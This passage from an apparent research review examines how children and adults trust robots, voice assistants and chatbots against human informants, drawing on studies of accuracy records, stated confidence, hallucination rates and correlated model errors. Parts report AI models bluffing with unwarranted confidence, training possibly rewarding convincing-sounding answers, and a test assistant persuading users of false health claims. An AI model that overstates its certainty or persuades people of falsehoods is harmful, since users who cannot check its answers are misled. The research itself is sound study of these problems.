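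In an online experiment published in 2024, Stower, Kappas and Sommer varied which informant was accurate. They showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a human and a robot naming objects. For some children, both informants had named familiar objects correctly; for others, only the robot had; and for the rest, only the human had. When only one informant had been accurate, children tended to endorse the names that informant gave. When both had been accurate, they chose the robot more often.

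In *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, Dolan (2024) adds that the youngest children liked the robot most and that older children increasingly favoured the human. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, five-year-olds were keener on the robot than three-year-olds. Both trends could come from children paying more attention to accuracy as they grow up. Baumann and colleagues' robot was always right, and the older children Dolan describes favoured the human most clearly when the human had been reliable.

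The youngest children's attraction to the robot is harder to explain. If three-year-olds like robots, they should have readily sided with one that had also been right. Perhaps the robot in the videos was more exciting than the one in the Canadian experiments. Children in the online experiment also tended to pick the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to, and Dolan mentions that the novelty of robots may have made them more popular.

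The most complete figures come from a kindergarten in south-eastern China, where 107 children aged four to six saw a picture of the robot Nao, paired with a synthetic voice, and a video of a woman. For about half of the children, the robot was always right about familiar things and the woman always wrong. For the rest, it was the reverse. Children endorsed the robot's name for a new object 87% of the time when the robot had been right and 23% of the time when the woman had been right. On questions about physics, animals and mathematics, they endorsed the robot's answers 71% to 75% of the time if it had been accurate and 28% to 36% if it had not.

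Swapping the two records therefore moved the children's endorsements by 38 to 64 percentage points, depending on the subject. On this measure, a record of accuracy clearly outweighed being human. Averaged over the two groups, the robot's share of endorsements was between 50% and 55% in every subject, whereas a preference for humans would have put it below 50%.

The record mattered less when children chose whom to ask. Children whose robot had been wrong still asked it 60% of the new mathematics questions, even though it had just told them that a picture of three dogs and a cat showed more cats than dogs. They may have expected a machine to be good with numbers regardless of its earlier answers. But after hearing both answers, they gave 72% of their endorsements to the woman.

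### One informant at a time

In other experiments, each child meets only one informant, a robot or a person, and nobody contradicts it. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, had 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watch either a robot or an adult name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. They then measured how willingly the children accepted new names from the same informant. Children of every age trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. When the informant had been inaccurate, older children distrusted the robot and the human about equally, but younger children distrusted the robot more.

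Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, added a voice assistant. They divided 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of just over four, into six groups, each of which met an accurate or inaccurate human, robot or voice assistant. The children trusted the accurate devices and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they trusted the humans whether or not they had been accurate.

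These results give limited support to the view that people side with the human. Young children did not trust an accurate person more than an accurate robot, but they were more forgiving when a person made mistakes than when a robot did.

Children seem to give less leeway when they find out straight away that a partner has lost them a point. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024), 168 children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game over Zoom with a video of either Nao or a woman called Anne. In each of eight rounds, the child saw a strange object with three possible names, heard the partner's guess and made a choice. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four, and the child learned the right answer each time.

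In the first round, 62% of children followed the robot and 61% followed the woman, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. After one mistake, 57% to 68% of the children in each group still followed their partner's next suggestion. After two mistakes, 25% to 43% did so in five of the six groups. In the sixth, where the woman responded to her mistakes with "ha ha I told you the wrong one", only two of the 28 children followed her. Averaged over the whole game, children's trust in the robot and in the woman did not differ significantly.

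Older children were more sceptical of both partners than younger children were. They were also less trusting of a robot that admitted a mistake without apologising, but an apology increased trust in the robot. The six- and seven-year-olds trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest this may be because children that age expect people to say sorry out of politeness. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design educational robots. The 168 adults who played the same game were more trusting than the older children.

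*Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) studied how preschool and school-age children gained, lost and regained trust while playing in person with a human or a humanoid robot. It also found no substantial difference between the two partners.

### How far the design explains the results

Experiments with one informant measure whether a child accepts an answer at all, while paired experiments measure which of two answers the child prefers, so the two methods can give different impressions of the same child.

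Suppose a three-year-old would accept 80% of new names from an accurate informant of either kind, 70% from an inaccurate human and 40% from an inaccurate robot. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern Li and Yow found in younger children. A child tested with only the inaccurate human would seem to trust her. If that human were paired with an accurate robot, she would be only ten points behind, and a small experiment could easily fail to detect that gap and find an even split, as Baumann and colleagues did at age three. If an accurate human were paired with an inaccurate robot, the gap would be 40 points and children would clearly prefer the human.

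So the two kinds of experiment may have picked up the same leniency towards people's mistakes. Baumann and colleagues tested only pairs in which the human was the less accurate informant, so this leniency would have worked against the more accurate one. If they had also tested pairs with a more accurate human, their three-year-olds might have appeared to use accuracy well.

The design may also explain why children preferred an accurate robot to an accurate human in Stower and colleagues' online experiment but trusted the two equally in Li and Yow's. When children choose between two equally accurate informants, a slight preference can produce a large majority. If every child found the robot a little more fun, all of them might choose it, even though each would have been just as willing to learn from the human alone.

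Geng and colleagues found that children trusted inaccurate humans, but Li and Yow's older children did not. Both studies tested one informant at a time, so the difference is more likely due to age than to design. Geng and colleagues' children were mostly three and four, and Li and Yow found leniency toward inaccurate humans only among their younger children. Neither experiment contradicts the finding that by age five, children usually rely on an informant's record of accuracy.

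At home, a child who asks a smart speaker a question usually hears one answer, as in the single-informant experiments. If a parent says the speaker is wrong, the child has to choose between two informants, as in the paired experiments. Mou and colleagues' review suggests that a second answer helps very young children use what they know about reliability, so a correction may help even a child who would never have questioned the speaker's answer unprompted. But a three-year-old may also follow the parent when the parent is wrong.

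### Voice assistants and the quality of an explanation

Children can easily tell that someone who calls a cup a shoe is wrong, but when the question is why it rains, they may have to go by how good the explanation sounds. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (Haber, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how 310 American children aged four to six judge such explanations. In one, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and "a child like you". In the other, 167 chose between an assistant and a teacher from their school. The assistant was Alexa, Siri or Google, whichever the child knew best.

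For each of five science questions, children first said whom they would ask. The experimenter then read out two explanations, one informative and one circular. For how fish breathe, the informative explanation was that they take in water through their gills and absorb the oxygen, and the circular one was that they breathe under the water and do not live on land. The assistant always gave the informative explanations for half of the children, and the person did for the other half.

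Children preferred the assistant to both the peer and the teacher, when choosing whom to ask and when choosing whose answer to endorse. In the experiment with a peer, children who favoured the assistant did so about equally often whether its explanations were informative or circular. Children judged people more strictly, and those who sided with the peer or the teacher did so on more of the five questions when that person's explanations were informative.

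The teacher fared better against the assistant. Children were more likely to endorse the assistant over the teacher when the assistant gave the informative explanations, so they paid some attention to quality. When asked who was better at answering science questions, they picked the assistant if it had given the informative answers, but were evenly divided if the teacher had. Six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did.

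These results seem to support the view that people side with the AI, but the assistant was a device the child knew, whereas the teacher was a picture of someone described only as teaching at the child's school. Haber and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that familiarity fully explains the results, because other research suggests that children prefer assistants for facts but not for personal matters. The wording of the endorsement question is another weakness, because the experimenter asked "Do you like what [Alexa/Siri/Google] or the child said?" and a child can like an answer without believing it.

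Haber and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which about 30 children aged five and six heard about obscure animals. The children preferred to ask an Amazon Echo, but when the device and a person gave answers, they endorsed both answers about equally. Similarly, the Chinese children asked the robot about mathematics but then believed the woman. A preference for asking a machine is therefore weak evidence that a child will believe it over a person.

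An informant can also gain trust by saying more. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) reports an experiment with 225 children aged four to eleven. One speaker made statements that had to be true but told the listener nothing, such as "a dibleur is a dibleur". Another made claims the children could not check, such as "a dibleur is a bird". Even four-year-olds preferred to learn from the second speaker, until her claims were clearly false. This preference is reasonable because people who know nothing about a subject often have little to say about it. It would be less useful with a chatbot, which can produce a detailed answer whether or not the answer is right.

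### Teachers, search engines and books

Older children have real teachers and real search engines to compare, and their preferences are less consistent. In a study of Chinese children aged five to eight by Judith Danovitch and two colleagues, one question was how many days Mars takes to orbit the sun. In the example given by MIT Technology Review, the internet's answer was 600 days and the teacher's was 700. The correct answer is 687, so the teacher was much closer.

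Published accounts differ on what the children did. MIT Technology Review reports that they overwhelmingly trusted the teacher and also preferred their peers to the internet. Guerrero and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, write that children of all ages showed no preference on scientific and historical questions, while adults chose the internet. They report that older children favoured the teacher on trivia, such as whether Americans prefer yellow or purple. Their account is probably the better guide because it separates the types of question, and it gives little support to the idea that children believe a teacher whatever the subject.

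In Guerrero and colleagues' own experiment with Spanish pupils, seven-year-olds showed no overall preference between their science teacher and a website, while ten-year-olds chose the teacher more often. Before either source had made a mistake, 22 of the 57 ten-year-olds picked the same source on both questions, and 20 of those 22 picked the teacher. After one source made a mistake, the ten-year-olds became more likely to choose that source. Guerrero and colleagues had no good explanation for this. It may be a chance result, but it gives no sign that these children were keeping track of which source had been accurate.

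Children favor search engines more when the alternative is a person with no special expertise. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children’s trust in Google’s ability to answer questions*, asked 164 children aged seven to ten whether Google or a person would give the better answer to questions about the past, the present and the future. Children of all ages preferred Google for past events, and their trust in it for current events rose with age. They doubted that either could predict the future but still preferred Google. Their usual reason was that Google has access to a wide range of information, which suggests they were judging each source by the information available to it.

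Children can also choose a machine while trusting people more. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, found this in interviews with 123 pupils in the fourth and fifth grades. The pupils said how they would learn about a topic if they had to present it a few hours later. One topic was earthquakes and the other was "blickets", an invented word that almost none of them claimed to know. In 74% of the 246 answers, pupils chose a "platform", the paper's term for a book or a digital source, and nearly nine in ten of those choices were digital. They chose people more often for blickets (33%) than for earthquakes (20%).

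Pupils then rated the source they had chosen on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Pupils who chose a platform | Pupils who chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| How much the source knows | 5.46 | 5.06 |
| How far they trust its answer | 5.06 | 6.14 |
| How much they expect to learn | 5.17 | 5.30 |
| How much they expect to enjoy it | 5.18 | 5.88 |

Each pupil rated only the source they chose, so the table compares different children and doesn't establish that children go to the internet despite trusting it less. Those who chose a person may have been unusually trusting of people, and those who chose Google might have rated a teacher even lower than Google. The imagined deadline also favoured the quickest source. Among the pupils who chose a platform despite expecting to learn little or not to enjoy it, about half mentioned time or ease of access.

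Goldstein and colleagues asked pupils what they would do if they got stuck. Among those who had started with a platform, 73% of answers involved switching to a different kind of approach, such as asking a person or taking a break. Pupils who had started with a person most often stayed with the same plan (48%). Some children may therefore use a search engine first and turn to people when they have difficulty. The interviews began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and a pupil who gets stuck now can ask a chatbot to explain again.

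### Health and homework

In two more recent studies, the questions named chatbots. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, had 125 children aged seven to fourteen choose between pairs of informants for questions about their own health. Children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time and a grown-up over a chatbot 60% of the time. The study is undated, but the answers were probably collected after Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025), an earlier abstract with the same title. That abstract appears to come from the same project and describes data collection that had not yet begun.

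The 98% figure is weak evidence that children prefer humans, because the doctor was an expert as well as a person. In the third pairing, children also chose the doctor over the grown-up 96% of the time, so medical expertise could explain nearly all of the doctor's advantage over the chatbot. The choice between a grown-up and a chatbot comes closer to isolating the effect of being human, and the majority there was only three children in five.

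Even those children may have been judging competence. When they explained their choices between a grown-up and a chatbot, 38% referred to the credibility of the source, 29% to their beliefs about technology and 19% to their relationship or comfort with a person. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but thought it could not experience things or empathise. A child with a stomach ache could reasonably count this against a chatbot, since the grown-up at home can see the child and may remember what the child ate for lunch.

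In March 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged nine to seventeen (Prothero, 2026, *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help*). Nearly a quarter said they would turn to a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult such as a teacher or parent. Of those who used AI, 85% had used it for schoolwork.

This shows where children start, but a child who starts with a chatbot may still believe a teacher who marks the answer wrong. The survey did not cover such disagreements. Only 51% of the children said that a teacher or their school had told them how to judge whether information from an AI is accurate.

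Children may also mean something unusual by trust. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes school pupils who built their own chatbots and then judged how trustworthy they were. Some called a chatbot trustworthy because it reliably gave the wrong answers they had designed it to give. Middle school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the designs justified, while high school pupils' trust matched that quality more closely. A survey that asks children whether they trust chatbots could therefore be partly measuring whether they think chatbots work as intended.

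### What robots naming objects can say about chatbots

Most of the experiments in which children learn how accurate a machine has been used scripted robots that named objects. They are good evidence that children can keep track of a machine's mistakes and, by about five, prefer an accurate machine to an inaccurate person. They also show that the machine does not need to look human for children to do this. Nothing suggests that a child who can judge the robot Cozmo's accuracy would be unable to judge a chatbot's, if the chatbot made equally obvious mistakes.

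In a typical robot experiment, one informant is always right and the other always wrong about things every preschooler knows. Real differences in accuracy take far more checking to detect than these experiments required. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and an older sister 80% of the time, with each question independent of the others. If a child checks four answers from each, the chance of seeing no mistakes is 81% for the chatbot and 41% for the sister. In about a third of cases (0.81 × 0.41), the child would see two perfect records and have no evidence for preferring either. Children also usually ask a chatbot because the answer is hard to check.

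Naming is also an unusual kind of knowledge, because a name is right only in the sense that people use it. A robot that calls a cup a shoe is plainly wrong, and no argument could show otherwise. Chatbots give reasons and respond to objections, which no scripted robot in these experiments did. Even the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often gave in to a language model they knew had been wrong four times in a row. Nobody knows whether a six-year-old who stops trusting a robot after two wrong names would also stop trusting a machine that could explain its mistakes away. To find out, experimenters would have to control a chatbot's accuracy, let children talk to it, and have a person contradict it.

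Finally, children in these experiments always knew which answer came from the machine. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, showed 37 children aged six to ten a mixture of texts and pictures, half from a teacher called Ms Shelby and half from a "SmartBot". The children identified the source correctly 49% of the time, which is about chance, and 49 adults did so 59% of the time. The SmartBot's texts and pictures came from models that are now old, so output from current models would probably be even harder to recognise. A child who has learned that a chatbot makes mistakes about animals cannot use that knowledge when reading an unlabelled paragraph about animals.

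## Does sounding sure outweigh being right?

People who have never checked a chatbot's record may have little to go on except how sure it sounds. If the assistant tells the woman that a cold wash is "completely safe" and her friend says "I think it'll shrink", the assistant has an advantage before either has given a reason. Whether that advantage is justified depends on how closely the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy.

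### Why confidence is a useful cue between people

In witness experiments, Tenney and colleagues showed that people lose more credibility for an error if they had sounded sure. A speaker who expects listeners to discover her mistakes therefore has a reason to save "definitely" for things she knows, which makes the word informative. This works only if listeners find out whether she was right and she has something to lose.

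People who consult an assistant often don't find out whether its answer was right. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. The results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, and a failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

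Many users do not check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read, while 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, so some users may have skipped the check because they did not plan to act on the answer.

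Without feedback, a model's errors may not reduce how much people rely on it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who were never told the right answers suspected the always-wrong model of more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but relied on it just as much.

A model also loses nothing by sounding sure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-3.5 to defend the same answer to a physics question with different degrees of confidence. It said it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not completely sure", as instructed, and gave reasons to match. A developer can lose customers if its model bluffs too often, but training may still reward bluffing. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer long, detailed ones, which could teach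 models to sound convincing. They also suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it tends to generate text that supports that answer.

People can bluff too, at least in typed conversations with strangers. Jones and colleagues assigned human advisers an answer to argue for, regardless of what they believed. In the last conversation, the advisers succeeded 50% of the time when arguing for their own answer and 48% when arguing against it. If their doubts had shown, the second figure should have been clearly lower. These advisers had no lasting reputation to protect, unlike a friend who would hear how the advice turned out.

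### Taking a stated confidence at its word

An AI says it is 90% sure of its answer to a question with two possible answers, and a person who disagrees says she is 70% sure. If both figures are accurate and their errors are independent, only the AI is right on 27% of questions (0.9 × 0.3), and only the person is right on 7% (0.1 × 0.7). They therefore disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI is right in 27/34, or about 79%, of those disagreements.

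Now suppose the AI is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. The AI alone is right in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of cases and the person alone in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%, so the AI is right in 18/46, or 39%, of their disagreements. A listener who believed both stated confidence levels would always side with the AI and get 60% of the questions right, compared with 70% if she always sided with the person.

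Exaggeration matters less if both informants exaggerate equally. If the AI were actually right 80% of the time and the human 60%, the AI would still be right in 73% of their disagreements. People who learn the outcomes can also easily detect a large exaggeration, since an AI that is right 60% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting at least nine out of ten answers right.

Chatbots often express confidence in words such as "likely", but *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) finds that the levels of uncertainty language models attach to such words differ substantially from those people attach to them. In tests of five commercial models, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the relationship between the confidence the models expressed in words and their accuracy ranged from a perfect match to the reverse. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM and Human Experts*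 (2025) found that health fact-checks written by language models expressed less certainty than those written by humans.

### How often models guess

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none:

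hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

As of early November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some easier questions were removed from the test in October, so the September figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

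A rate of 51% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table shows what three of these rates would imply if each model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions and gave no partial answers. The 60 is a made-up figure, used to keep knowledge equal across the models.

| Hallucination rate | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 62 | 2 | 3% |
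| 51% | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 92% | 97 | 37 | 38% |

If the first model answers a question at all, that is good evidence that its answer is right. The same inference would often mislead someone using the third model, even though the two models know equally much. A user who switches between assistants would need to adjust for this difference, but she couldn't detect it from a single answer. The test does not measure how sure the wrong answers sound.

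### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a language model's responses convey its uncertainty to users. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and the researchers could read these probabilities, but chatbot users normally can't. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either general-knowledge trivia or multiple choice on subjects such as physics and history.

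People's estimates matched the models' accuracy much less closely than the models' own probabilities did, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly too high. Part of this *calibration gap* may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore have guessed too high.

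That objection does not explain the *discrimination gap*, the difference in how well people and models told right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models' own probabilities favoured the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, and people's estimates did so about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. All three models are now old, and a newer model's explanations might convey uncertainty better.

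In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers that varied in confidence and length. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", in about nine words. People trusted answers more when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, which is no real difference.

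AI advisers probably gain an advantage over human ones by writing more. When Jones and colleagues compared the two, the median AI message had 237 characters and the median human message 56, though both kinds of adviser took about half a minute between messages. Maier and colleagues found that AI advisers also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, 17% of students who had been confidently right switched to a wrong answer after seeing a one-line hint naming it, compared with 42% after a conversation with the model. The conversation added arguments and replies as well as words, so length may explain only part of the difference. Landes and colleagues found no such benefit from adding sensible reasons to moral advice.

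### False health advice in a friendly style

A chatbot can also become more convincing by being more pleasant to talk to. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were helping to test a new health assistant, which then gave them false information. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

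Some participants used a highly conversational version of the assistant and others a plainer one. The Russian newspaper Век (2026) reports in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* that the conversational version greeted people, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter as though typing. Participants found the false information more credible when it came from this version.

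Liao and Sundar trace the effect to what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made people less inclined to think this way, so they trusted the assistant more. It did not make them think the assistant was more accurate or objective, so the added trust seems to have come from how the assistant spoke.

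The experiment also varied whether participants could check the claims. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could click if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but checking did. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to check is a useful comparison.

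Because the assistant's claims were false, the experiment cannot show whether a friendly style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more trusting of both. It also included no doctor or friend to contradict the assistant. The effect may not extend to every kind of conversation. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment in which nearly 1,000 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another inaccurate belief with a language model. The conversations reduced those beliefs whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human, and a human-like tone made no significant difference. Tone may matter less when a model offers evidence, as it did there, than when it makes an unsupported claim about ginger.

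### When expressed doubt helps people choose

An AI's confidence can help a listener decide when to trust the human instead, if the AI sounds unsure about the answers it is likely to get wrong. Suppose an AI says it is sure on half of the questions, and is right on 90% of those and 50% of the rest. A friend is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. The AI is also right 70% of the time overall, but a listener who follows the AI when it is sure and the friend when it is not will be right 80% of the time.

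The gain disappears if the friend finds the same questions hard. If she is right on 90% of the questions the AI is sure about and 50% of the others, the same strategy gives 70%, no better than always following either one. The strategy therefore helps only if the AI expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong, and the friend knows more than the AI does about the questions it is unsure of.

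The results of Steyvers and colleagues fit this analysis. To estimate the effect of matching a model's wording to its real uncertainty, they kept only the ratings from their second experiment where the two matched, such as ratings of an "I am not sure" explanation for an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller. But matched wording did not make participants more accurate when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Few had specialist knowledge to draw on. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

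*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty estimates that tracked errors less reliably. In the experiment, 192 people received eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability. Participants could also search the web or open links supplied with the answers.

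Showing the AI's uncertainty in more detail did not make people more careful. Shading individual words made them agree with the AI more often, and scoring each step made them check outside sources less. The step scores and the single score both made people less confident in their own answers, but neither increased agreement with the AI. No version reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues chose the answers without regard to how accurate the uncertainty scores were, because current methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of the uncertainty displays possible now, but weaker evidence about the effects of well-calibrated ones.

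The phrasing of doubt also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more effectively than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. But hedging can lower trust in right and wrong answers alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Small differences in stated certainty may have little effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, and adding an explanation made no difference.

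Explanations are more helpful when they contain something a person can test. In the experiment with law school admission questions, the best explanations helped people catch nearly half of the AI's mistakes while still accepting most of its right answers. The information needed to answer such questions is on the page, so a reader can follow the AI's reasoning and find the step that fails. Readers can't do this with specialist questions about medicine or physics. Links to sources might help there, if the reader opens them and can judge what they say. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that while access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, citations can also raise trust when they give the answer little support.

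What people already know also affects whether they can use an AI's warning that it is unsure. In a small exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the people least sure of their own answer followed the AI 81.8% of the time when the two disagreed, compared with 35.9% for the surest. The least sure also have the least knowledge to fall back on when the AI says it is unsure. A friend who has washed a wool rug could help them, but none of these experiments on expressed doubt gave participants a human adviser, so we don't know whether an assistant's "I'm not sure" would lead them to listen to one.

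## Do several AIs count as a consensus?

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot within seconds. Suppose the woman with the rug asks three assistants and all three answer that a cold wash is safe, while her friend still says the rug will shrink. Three-year-olds tend to side with a majority against a lone dissenter, and adults often do too. Whether she should side with the assistants depends on how they came to agree.

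### Two reasons to follow a majority

*Conformity* means changing one's answer to match what others have said. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for it. Under *informational influence*, people follow others because the others probably know more. Under *normative influence*, they follow because they might lose the group's approval if they disagree.

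In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after hearing actors give an obviously wrong answer. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), participants gave the wrong answer 2.8% of the time after hearing it from one actor, 12.8% after two and 33.3% after three, and larger majorities had no greater effect. Participants could see the right answer for themselves, so reluctance to stand out probably explains much of the effect.

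A chatbot may well know more than its user, so informational influence can apply to machines. Normative influence should be weaker, because a chatbot cannot shun anyone. Experiments with groups of robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one version of Asch's experiment in which people did not conform significantly to robots, and another in which they did. Tsuchiya and Baba, reviewing similar work, write that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual judgments, but more when the task is uncertain, such as reading emotions. That pattern suggests people follow robots mainly for information.

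Yet some people do feel pressure from a group of chatbots. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, keeping the arguments the same. When the agents disagreed with participants, people who heard three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who heard one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. People facing several agents also reported more pressure to agree. However, each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents made a significant difference on video games but not on self-driving cars. Neither question has an agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people followed the agents into error.

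### Why independence matters

Suppose each of the three assistants is right about 70% of laundry questions, and the friend is right about 85%. The question has two possible answers, and the friend's errors are independent of the assistants'. The three assistants can agree against her in only two ways: they are all right and she is wrong, or they are all wrong and she is right. The chance that the assistants are right is therefore:

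(chance all three are right × 0.15) / (chance all three are right × 0.15 + chance all three are wrong × 0.85)

If the assistants' errors are also independent of one another, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.3³ = 2.7%. The formula then gives a probability of 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.023), or 0.69, that the assistants are right, so the woman should believe them. If the assistants are in effect copies, all three are right on 70% of questions and all three are wrong on 30%. The probability is then 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.255), or 0.29, so she should believe her friend.

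| AIs agreeing against the friend | Chance they are right if independent | Chance they are right if copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 29% |
| 3 | 69% | 29% |
| 5 | 92% | 29% |

If the three assistants behave as copies on only 16% of questions and independently on the rest, the friend is as likely to be right as they are. With any more copying, the friend is more likely to be right. The woman can't tell from the assistants' answers how much the assistants have in common.

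Different AI models seem to make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies. Someone who consults the best assistants available may therefore be choosing those whose errors are most similar.

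In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about world events. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The study measured error as the gap between a forecast and an outcome scored 0 or 1. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore depends on the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts would have somewhat correlated errors, and this accounts for part of the 0.77. The three models are also old now.

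In newer research, models still make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user would not have known which one to believe. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models' votes counted just as much.

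Models can also influence one another if they see each other's answers before replying. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that language models conformed to a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4% when the experiment presented the members as fellow AIs in contrast to humans. Agreement among AIs is therefore weaker evidence if they discussed the question than if they answered separately.

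### Counting one source several times

People could allow for shared sources by noticing them and giving repeated claims less weight. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether they do. In the first of five experiments, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article.

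Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points, which was not significantly different. People were good at picking out the cited experts from a list afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition.

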